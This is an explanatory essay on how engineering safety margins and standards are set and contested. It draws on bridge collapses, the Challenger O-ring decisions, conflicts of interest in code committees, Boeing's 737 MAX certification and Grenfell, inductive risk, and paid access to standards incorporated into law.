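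The British government required Fowler and Baker to design the Forth Bridge for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and the bridge took about 54,000 tons of steel. During construction, a large wind gauge on an island in the firth generally recorded much lower pressures. Some of the steel therefore provided reassurance, along with strength the bridge was unlikely to need. It is hard to say how much, because the fact that the bridge still carries trains doesn't show whether less steel would have been enough.

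The Golden Gate Bridge's safety margin proved useful in 1987, when the authorities closed the bridge to vehicles for its 50th anniversary. So many people walked onto it that they became the heaviest load it had ever carried, and the main span sagged. If each person weighs 150 pounds and takes up 2.5 square feet, a crowd weighs 60 pounds per square foot. A 3,500-pound car that occupies 20 feet of a 12-foot lane averages about 15. Someone reviewing the bridge in 1986 might reasonably have judged some of its strength unnecessary.

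### One extension too many

Long success with a method can also lead engineers to trust it in conditions in which nobody has tested it. Paul Sibly studied this in his 1977 doctoral thesis on bridge failures and wrote an article on it with his adviser, A. C. Walker. According to Engineers Ireland, they examined 143 accidents and picked out a few in which designers had followed accepted methods but unknowingly introduced "a new type of behaviour." The main cases involve five different assumptions.

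Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee in Chester relied on the assumption that wrought-iron ties would support a long cast-iron girder as well as they seemed to support short ones. Single castings longer than about 30 feet were uncommon, so builders joined several end to end and added the ties as a precaution. Stephenson extended this arrangement to almost 100 feet. The government inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges were apparently working. The bridge collapsed in 1847, just after workers had added gravel to the track bed.

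For the Tay Bridge, Bouch assumed a wind force that may have been barely a fifth of the force on the night of the disaster. That allowance may have been enough for lower, heavier bridges, but it was too small for tall, light piers across an exposed estuary. The Tay fits the pattern less well than the others because none of its spans was unusually long, and the president of the court of inquiry also blamed bad construction and maintenance. A modern study of photographs of the wreck found many broken fastenings, which suggests that passing trains had gradually weakened the metal.

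The Forth Bridge's success led engineers elsewhere to copy it. The Quebec Bridge was to have an 1,800-foot span, the longest cantilever in the world by almost 100 feet. Its designers had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet but kept weight estimates that were too low for the larger bridge. For an evenly spread load, the bending moment grows with the square of the span, so the longer span alone raised it by about 27%. The designers also relied on rules for compression members (the parts that resist squeezing) that nobody had tested on pieces of that size. The bridge fell during construction in 1907 and killed 75 of the 86 workers on it. According to a case study from UNC Charlotte, the bridge company's chief engineer had never worked on a span longer than about 300 feet. The company relied on a consultant, Theodore Cooper, one of the foremost American bridge builders of his day.

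Designers of suspension bridges in the 1930s treated wind as a steady sideways push. This assumption had worked for heavy, stiff decks, but they were making decks narrower and shallower, and had stopped using the diagonal stays that the nineteenth-century engineer John Roebling used to limit motion. Several new bridges moved unexpectedly in the wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, one of the most slender, shook until it broke apart in a wind of 42 miles per hour in 1940.

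In 1970, bridges at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne fell during construction. Both used box girders, large hollow beams of thin steel plate. Designers had assumed that rules for stockier girders would still work for these, but thin plates buckle more easily if they are slightly bent or if welding has left stresses in them. At West Gate, the builders' attempt to correct a misfit between two halves of a span also contributed to the collapse.

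A larger safety factor might have saved some of these bridges, but only by luck, because the designers had applied the factor to the wrong kind of failure. Similarly, according to an article in The Conversation, safety factors that keep simple designs safe may stop working when designs become clever.

### Does a bridge type fail every thirty years?

The bridge failures came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, at intervals of 28 to 33 years. Sibly and Walker admitted that this pattern might be coincidence, but suggested that each generation of engineers may fail to tell the next where its methods stop working.

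Random accidents would rarely form such a regular pattern if the bridges had been chosen in advance. But Sibly and Walker had many accidents to choose from, and other choices would have spoiled the pattern. For example, the suspension bridge at Wheeling, Virginia, had the longest span in the world when it opened in 1849, and the wind destroyed it five years later. The generational explanation also fits the dates poorly. The Forth Bridge opened in 1890, and its most ambitious successor fell only 17 years later. Engineers also retire every year, so it is unclear why a whole profession should forget something at once.

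Petroski describes a test of the idea in his *American Scientist* essay. In the early 1990s he suggested that a major failure might occur around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck. No completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by 2004. He instead counted toward the forecast two new footbridges, in Paris and London, which the authorities had closed because they swayed so badly. Neither collapsed, so the forecast was correct only if "failure" includes cases like these.

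The footbridges are still good evidence that engineers can carry an assumption too far. According to an AISC (2006) article on patterns of failure, the designers of London's Millennium Bridge did not re-examine the assumption that walkers load a bridge only vertically. Walkers also push slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. When the bridge began to sway, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Making a bridge stronger does little to prevent this. The damping ratio measures how quickly a bridge's swaying dies away. At a ratio of 1%, small pushes in time with the sway eventually move the bridge as far as a steady push 1 / (2 × 0.01) = 50 times as large.

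Engineers had seen such swaying before. The Golden Gate Bridge moved sideways under its crowd in 1987, as did a bridge in Auckland during a protest in 1975, but footbridge designers generally treated both as oddities of road bridges. One alternative to the generational theory does not require a fixed interval between failures. It holds that engineers pay less attention to old failures when their field is advancing quickly. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski, 1995) finds that engineers seem to have heeded the lessons of such failures least during long periods of great technical progress.

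### The O-rings of *Challenger*

Engineers had far more warning before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings, and neither the contractor, Morton Thiokol, nor NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, expected the gas to touch them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* gives the history.

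| Date | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | In a test, pressure opened the joint instead of closing it | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems |
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review for the next flight did not hear of it |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup | NASA waived its requirement for a backup in March 1983 |
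| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted the possibility of some erosion on later flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past two primary rings between segments | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for every flight |

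The decision to accept erosion rested on a calculation that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and on a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The damage from April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that such a result should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too.

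NASA's leak checks also made the damage more likely. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the test better but blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with trouble in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect.

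One argument for continuing to fly was that gas had eroded a ring to a depth of only a third of its radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the eroded ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor because the beam was not designed to crack at all. The formula for predicting erosion was also rough, with some data points at twice the fitted value. If erosion could easily be double the prediction, even the claimed factor of three would be only 1.5.

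Feynman's objection seems right. The design allowed no erosion, but Mulloy testified that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base." The officials had begun comparing new damage with earlier damage instead of with the design, so once they had accepted one damaged ring, the next looked normal.

Cold was a separate problem. In a laboratory test in 1985, Thiokol squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and the joints on *Challenger* were at about 31°F.

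The flight record also gave some evidence about temperature. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had recovered boosters from 23 flights. Hot gas had reached a ring between segments on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with trouble is 35 / 8,855, or 1 in 253. All four cold flights also used the highest air-test pressure in those joints, which complicates the comparison, but among the 15 flights at that pressure the chance is still only 1 in 91. The Rogers Commission plotted the data with and without the trouble-free flights. Without them, the plot shows problems at both 53°F and 75°F, and a reader could easily miss the pattern.

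On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' advice to wait for warmer weather. The Rogers Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to that evening's teleconference.

### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

Feynman found that the estimates of about a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle came mostly from working engineers, and those of 1 in 100,000 from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. The range safety officer had instead looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and believed that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which roughly doubles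 the risk.

The contrast between engineers and managers was less clear for the shuttle's main engines, where being an engineer evidently did not guarantee a cautious estimate. Marshall's engineers put the chance of a failure caused by the engines at 1 in 300, and their managers claimed 1 in 100,000. But engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

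The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, as Big Think notes, or about 1.5%. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight was badly wrong, since it would put the chance of two or more losses at about one in a million. The record doesn't confirm the engineers' estimate for any particular part, because NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986 and the second loss, *Columbia* in 2003, began when a piece of foam struck its wing.

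### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that engineers and managers followed the rules and, in doing so, together came to believe the booster joint was safe enough. She rejected the common view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. Inspectors found damage that the design did not allow. Engineers analysed it by accepted methods, made a repair or a change, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew and came back, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the damage became part of what people expected. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the same sequence with the putty. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage in which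 Vaughan says this let people carry on although they "continually faced evidence that something was wrong."

Vaughan disagreed with Feynman, who compared flying with damaged rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her reply that nobody was playing that game, because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She also thought the commission had misunderstood NASA's waivers, which sounded to outsiders like ignoring a rule but were a formal procedure with its own paperwork. Both could be right, since Feynman was describing the risk and Vaughan what people believed about it.

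Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but thinks it may excuse the managers too easily. People can follow every procedure to cover a choice they know is dangerous, so showing that the managers followed the rules does not settle whether they were to blame. Vaughan also had relatively limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than the NASA records suggest. Thiokol's managers excluded the engineers from the final decision, and the company may have kept quiet until NASA asked because a contractor finds it hard to tell its customer to stop.

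Other evidence supports explanations that stress management pressure. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year. It approved the waiver of March 1983 less than a week before a launch, and two officials told the commission that it was meant to let that flight go ahead, although the man who signed it denied this. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and that they failed to inform senior officials.

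The documents from the summer of 1985 support parts of both accounts. On July 31, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in a memo that a failure between segments could be a catastrophe with "loss of human life." The memo makes it hard to believe that everyone sincerely thought the joint was safe. But at a briefing less than three weeks later, NASA headquarters heard both that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical" and that it was safe to keep flying. People hiding a known danger would hardly have told headquarters both things. Vaughan's explanation seems to fit the years of gradual acceptance best, while pressure from managers seems more important on the night before the launch. Vaughan herself thought that production pressure had shaped the culture in which people made these judgments.

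### Why one lack of feedback produces both errors

A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. Before *Challenger* was lost, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of 24 successes in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability was 99.98%. The successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

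A bridge designer whose 24 bridges are all sound learns little from them about how large her safety margins need to be, so her next design depends on other pressures. If she mainly fears a lawsuit, she keeps the margin or adds to it, and because too large a margin doesn't cause a collapse, she doesn't find out that she has added too much. If she is short of money or time, she trims the margin. The next bridge will probably stand too, and she may take that as proof that the trimming was safe.

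Engineers learn more from partial failures if they compare them with what the design predicted. On the shuttle's second flight, an O-ring that should not have eroded at all lost 0.053 inches, which was evidence against the design. NASA gave more weight to the shuttle's safe return. Excess strength takes more deliberate effort to find, because a part that is too strong doesn't crack or leak. Someone has to measure the stresses in it or load a specimen until it breaks.

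The same bridge can contribute to both excessive caution and overconfidence. After the Tay disaster, Fowler and Baker gave the Forth Bridge enough steel to calm a frightened public, and no later event showed how much of it was unnecessary. The bridge's success then encouraged engineers at Quebec to build a longer span of the same type. But that success showed only that a very heavy cantilever could stand, not how much lighter or longer the next one could safely be.

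## Whose interests shape a professional safety standard?

The Thiokol managers who overruled their engineers were under pressure to keep a customer. Similar pressures can affect a safety standard while it is being written. A manufacturer may pay the expert who judges its product, and its employees may sit on the committee that writes the rule. A profession may earn fees from the tests and inspections its own standards require. People who train in one field also tend to share views about what a technology is worth. Fischhoff and colleagues count professional values as well as financial ones among the influences on expert judgment. For example, an engineer may favor slender bridges without having any financial interest in them.

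### Committees with competitors on them

A heating boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode, so ASME's boiler code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small rival, Hydrolevel, began selling a probe with a short time delay. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, and without the delay the probe would sometimes have cut off the fuel needlessly. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what followed.

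John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's office passed the letter to Hardin to answer, and a full-time ASME employee signed his reply without checking it. The reply said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not satisfy the code.

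An appeals court later pointed out that the reply's reasoning was poor, because an installer can mount the probe higher. If a boiler loses an inch of water a minute and the delay lasts 15 seconds, the level drops a quarter of an inch before the fuel stops. With the probe half an inch above the danger mark, the water would still be a quarter of an inch above the mark when the fuel stopped.

ASME told Hydrolevel in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers stayed wary. The society investigated in 1974, after a newspaper article, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

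Six of the nine justices upheld the antitrust verdict against ASME. Five of them reasoned that a society is liable when its officers misuse the authority it appears to have given them, even if it neither approved of their conduct nor stood to benefit. Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about its boiler code, and that one fraudulent answer had led to a judgment of more than $7 million (which the appeals court had sent back for recalculation). The companies that employed James and Hardin had settled for $800,000 between them. Powell's complaint about the penalty seems fair. But ASME afterward began to publish its answers to technical inquiries, which suggests that the majority was right to think the society could supervise its volunteers better.

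The U.S. Supreme Court also quoted an internal recommendation that McDonnell & Miller keep James. The recommendation praised his skill in getting code bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and linked this to a market share above 70%.

The second case concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Nearly all of it was steel when Indian Head, a manufacturer, proposed that the National Electrical Code also accept plastic. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the code, approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court described how Allied, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, worked with others to recruit 230 people to join the association and vote no. Together they spent over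 $100,000 on the effort. One recruit was the wife of a sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If every recruit voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

Allied claimed immunity because American law protects people who lobby the government, and governments routinely adopt the electrical code. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that everyone understood that the association's members represented interest groups. The justices ruled against Allied, seven to two. They held that a private association is not a legislature merely because legislatures copy its code, and that obeying the association's rules is no defence if those rules fail to keep interested members from biasing the result. Indian Head kept its award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

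The steel makers may have been right about the fire risk. There was scientific reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. The 1984 code accepted plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys. Allied's financial interest did not make its position wrong, but the 230 recruits, few of whom had the technical papers, added nothing to what was known about the fumes. In both cases, the company with the most to gain wanted the stricter rule, so a cautious standard can protect a manufacturer's sales as well as the public.

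Standards bodies try to prevent such abuses with rules on committee balance. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits many of them, has traditionally asked that no single interest hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety. On a committee of 30, manufacturers could have ten seats and would need six more votes for a majority. *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that the participation of interested members is ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith.

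Balance rules depend on how a committee classifies its members. Hardin worked for an insurer, which would normally count as a separate interest from a manufacturer. But the conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in that insurer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. Interests with the same number of seats may also not put in equal effort. A manufacturer can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for a decade, while the tenants of a building with a boiler have no one paid to attend.

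### Safety findings by the manufacturer's staff

James and Hardin had to mislead ASME's office to get their ruling, but in American aircraft certification some of the manufacturer's employees make official findings themselves. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises Boeing to have selected employees decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. Boeing pays their salaries, which creates a conflict of interest. Frontier AI developers have a similar conflict when their own staff judge whether a model is safe to release.

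The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe depends on someone deciding which failures would be catastrophic. Boeing put an unwanted activation of MCAS in less serious categories, largely because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. Under that classification, MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

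The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012 and called the condition catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. An employee authorised to act for the FAA also agreed that Boeing should avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, since that might have meant more scrutiny and pilot training. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees who responded reported undue pressure.

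Other official reviews put less blame on delegation. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. But that finding is hard to separate from delegation, because Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and the people who understood the change best worked for Boeing.

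A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing chooses for this work, prohibited interference with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. An expert panel created under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against its members. In 2019 the FAA had also taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

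### Tests, certificates and advice for sale

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found systematic dishonesty among the companies that made the cladding panels and insulation.

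Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2005 onward showing that they burned much worse when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. It concealed this from the market. Celotex added fire-resistant boards to the test rig for its insulation and did not mention them in its marketing. Kingspan relied on a 2005 test to sell insulation for tall buildings for years, although it had changed the product since the test.

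Other organisations should have caught this, but the manufacturers were their customers. The Building Research Establishment, a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, carried out many of the large fire tests. The inquiry found unprofessional conduct, poor oversight and a lack of scientific rigour in that work. It also found that the British Board of Agrément, which issues certificates for building products, had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. Manufacturers pay for certification and the residents who depend on it do not, so a certifier that rejects too many products can lose business to a more lenient one.

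Official guidance was inadequate too. It relied partly on a rating called Class 0, which mainly measured how a product's surface behaved in a fire. A panel with a thin aluminium skin could pass even if its core was highly flammable. In a large test for the government in 2001, such a panel burned violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry partly blamed a later drive to cut regulation, so political interests were involved as well as commercial ones.

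Exova, which employed the fire engineers on the Grenfell Tower refurbishment, stated in draft reports that the work would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building, subject to a later analysis. Exova never did the analysis or finished the report, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry held that the firm bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. At the time, anyone in Britain could call themselves a fire engineer. The inquiry recommended making fire engineering a regulated profession with protected status.

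The government set up an expert panel on fire engineering in April 2025. Engineering Council's *Fire engineers authoritative statement professional expectations* describes the profession as having uneven education routes and variable skills. In December 2025 the Fire Engineers Advisory Panel (2025) set out what a competent fire engineer should know, and the UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) explained how ministers planned to carry out the recommendations. By May 2026 the government had completed 21 of the inquiry's 61 recommendations, according to Inside Housing's *Call for evidence on building professions strategy launched*, and some of the others need new legislation. Police expected to send prosecutors files on up to 57 people and 20 organisations, and charging decisions could come as late as June 2027.

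Better training should prevent some mistakes, but a highly qualified fire engineer still depends on developers for work. Two other proposals deal with money more directly. The government plans a single regulator for construction. *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that this regulator will not test or certify products because doing so would create a conflict of interest. The government also wants a mandatory code of conduct for fire risk assessors, who inspect existing buildings. Inside Housing's *Government to certify fire risk assessors as £70m pledged for building safety* quotes the government's concern that assessors, or the firms they work for, may profit from their own recommendations. A firm might charge £500 for an assessment and then make £10,000 from fitting the fire doors it recommended. This gives it a reason to be too cautious, unlike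 a certifier competing for manufacturers' business, which has a reason to be too lenient.

### The case for letting insiders write the rules

These cases do not show that outsiders would write better standards. ASME's boiler code was about 18,000 pages long by 1982, and most people who could answer a hard question about it made, insured or operated boilers. Allied argued that state and local governments lacked the expertise to second-guess the electrical code, which was probably true. An outsider could easily ban time delays on boiler probes because a faster cut-off sounds safer, without knowing that surging water would then cause needless shutdowns. A caretaker frustrated by shutdowns every few hours might disconnect the device.

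Fear of lawsuits makes manufacturers careful, as it does engineers, and a company whose boilers explode also loses orders. But the threat of a loss influences a decision only if the decision-makers think the loss is likely enough. Suppose admitting that pilots needed more training would force a manufacturer to discount 200 aircraft by $1 million each. Keeping quiet would save the company $200 million, while a disaster would cost it about $20 billion, roughly what the MAX crisis cost Boeing. On money alone, keeping quiet pays unless managers think it raises the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. Managers as confident as NASA's were about the shuttle would see little reason to worry.

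Reputation has a similar weakness. It disciplines a company well when its products fail often and soon after they are sold, as a bad car does. But flammable cladding can be on a tower for decades before a fire, and by then the people who sold it may have retired.

### Why a disinterested expert still makes value choices

Even with no financial interests involved, someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

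The same reasoning applies to a cladding panel. Let p be the chance, after testing, that the panel is dangerous. Let A be the harm from approving a dangerous panel and R the harm from rejecting a safe one. Approval does less expected harm than rejection when pA is smaller than (1 − p)R, which means when

p < R / (A + R)

An expert who considers wrongly approving a panel 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it will tolerate about a 1% chance that the panel is dangerous. One who considers it nine times as bad will tolerate a 10% chance. If the tests leave a 5% chance of danger, the first expert will reject the panel and the second will approve it, even though they agree about the evidence and neither has money at stake.

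Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, since they can report the 5% and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. Someone who reports 5% has already judged the evidence for that figure good enough and made many smaller decisions, such as which test rig to use and which odd results to discard.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes how pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. The rats had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, and the last review of the slides, in 1990, was done for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin. Some slides are borderline, but pathologists still have to classify them. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cause of cancer may count a doubtful growth as a tumour, while one who worries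 more about needless regulation may not. Both can be honest, but an industry facing regulation has a reason to hire the second.

Jeffrey's proposal still seems useful for safety standards. A fire laboratory can report how hot the top of the test wall became and let a public authority set the limit. That would separate much of the measurement from the decision about acceptable risk, even if measuring still involved some value choices. But somebody has to set a limit, because an inspector must either approve the wall or reject it.

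A committee of unpaid engineers might set a safety limit without seeking personal gain. But if they had all trained in similar offices, they would probably weigh builders' costs against residents' safety in similar ways. Residents could accept all the test results and still disagree with that weighting.

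## Can the public see and challenge the judgment?

Residents who want to challenge how a committee weighed their safety against builders' costs first have to find out what it decided. They may have to buy the document that contains the rule. The document may omit the reasons for the rule because nobody wrote them down. Even if the reasons are on record, residents may need an engineer to judge them. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. A free copy of the boiler code, for instance, would not explain why the safety factor is 3.5.

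### Laws that people have to buy

When a government adopts a private standard, the law often gives only the standard's title and edition, a practice called incorporation by reference. For example, Philadelphia has adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which belongs to a private body. That code requires builders to follow certain standards from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), another private body, which sells them individually or by subscription. A homeowner who wants to know whether a contractor broke the law may therefore have to buy an ASTM standard.

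Standards bodies say they need the income from selling standards. Volunteers write most of the text, but sales help pay for staff and meetings. If free access reduced sales, a body could ask for larger contributions from manufacturers, who already have the strongest interest in what the standards contain. The rules would be easier for the public to read but could become less independent. The seriousness of this risk depends on how much of the body's income comes from standards that have become law.

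American courts have seen little evidence that free online access to standards reduces their sales. Public.Resource.Org, a small non-profit, posted hundreds of standards that had been incorporated into law, and ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting them free of charge for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court noted that the standards bodies had not shown any harm to their sales after years of free posting. It did not rule that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

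In April 2026 another appeals court extended this reasoning to a company, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). UpCodes lets anyone with an account read the standards for free and charges for extra tools. It had posted ten ASTM standards in the editions that the 2018 building code requires, nine of which ASTM had since updated. A builder needs the old edition to obey the law and the new one to follow current good practice, so free copies of the old edition might not hurt sales of the new one. The judges said they did not know what share of ASTM's revenue came from standards that are law. They refused to order UpCodes to take the documents down while the lawsuit continues, but left the question of financial harm open.

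Congress may settle the matter differently. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a bill usually called the Pro Codes Act, would let a standards body keep its copyright if it let people read the incorporated text online for free. The body could require readers to open an account, and anyone who accused it of breaking these terms would have to prove it. The bill's sponsors count more than 23,000 sections of federal regulations that incorporate standards. IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) reports that earlier versions failed. In ARL's *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes* (2026), research libraries object that the bill would interfere with their ability to give the public access to the law. Venneri, testifying for ASME, objected that requiring free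 publication would favour some standards bodies' business models and undermine others.

A read-only page is probably enough for a homeowner who wants to check one clause. It is less useful to a tenants' group that wants to reprint a table in its newsletter, or to a researcher who wants to compare fifty editions by computer.

European law has moved further towards free access. The dispute there concerned harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Manufacturers don't have to follow them, but a product that meets them is legally presumed to comply with the law. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the case, reports that in 2018 Public.Resource.Org and another group asked the Commission for four of these standards, which EU rules on toys and chemicals referred to. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests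 of CEN, the body that held the copyright. In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the four (case C-588/21 P).

The Court of Justice left copyright unchanged. In Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), the standards bodies stressed that their rights were intact, while the applicants' lawyers expected a "full reset" of the system. After the Commission began to grant access, two international standards bodies asked a lower EU court to annul one of its decisions. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed legislating for free access through dedicated online repositories. About 3,650 standards would become free, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*. The European Parliament and the Council still have to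 examine the proposal, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* notes.

A Dutch case about cigarettes shows that free access may achieve little by itself. EU law limits the tar a cigarette gives off to 10 mg, as measured by a smoking machine under an international (ISO) standard. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. If 60% of what the machine draws in is air from the holes, a cigarette that measures 8 mg could deliver roughly 8 / 0.4 = 20 mg with the holes closed. The Dutch public health institute found that virtually all filter cigarettes on the market could exceed the limits under a more intense test, according to Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist*.

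An anti-smoking foundation wanted the Dutch authorities to act on this. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the foundation must have free and effective access to the ISO method. But as Baldari (2026) reports, the court also ruled that if the standards are accessible, nobody can use another method to challenge whether cigarettes comply. This stops each side from choosing its own test, which would leave the limit with little meaning. But the foundation objected to the test itself. It can now check whether a laboratory followed the method, but it must ask legislators, rather than judges, to replace the method.

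### A safety standard without a number

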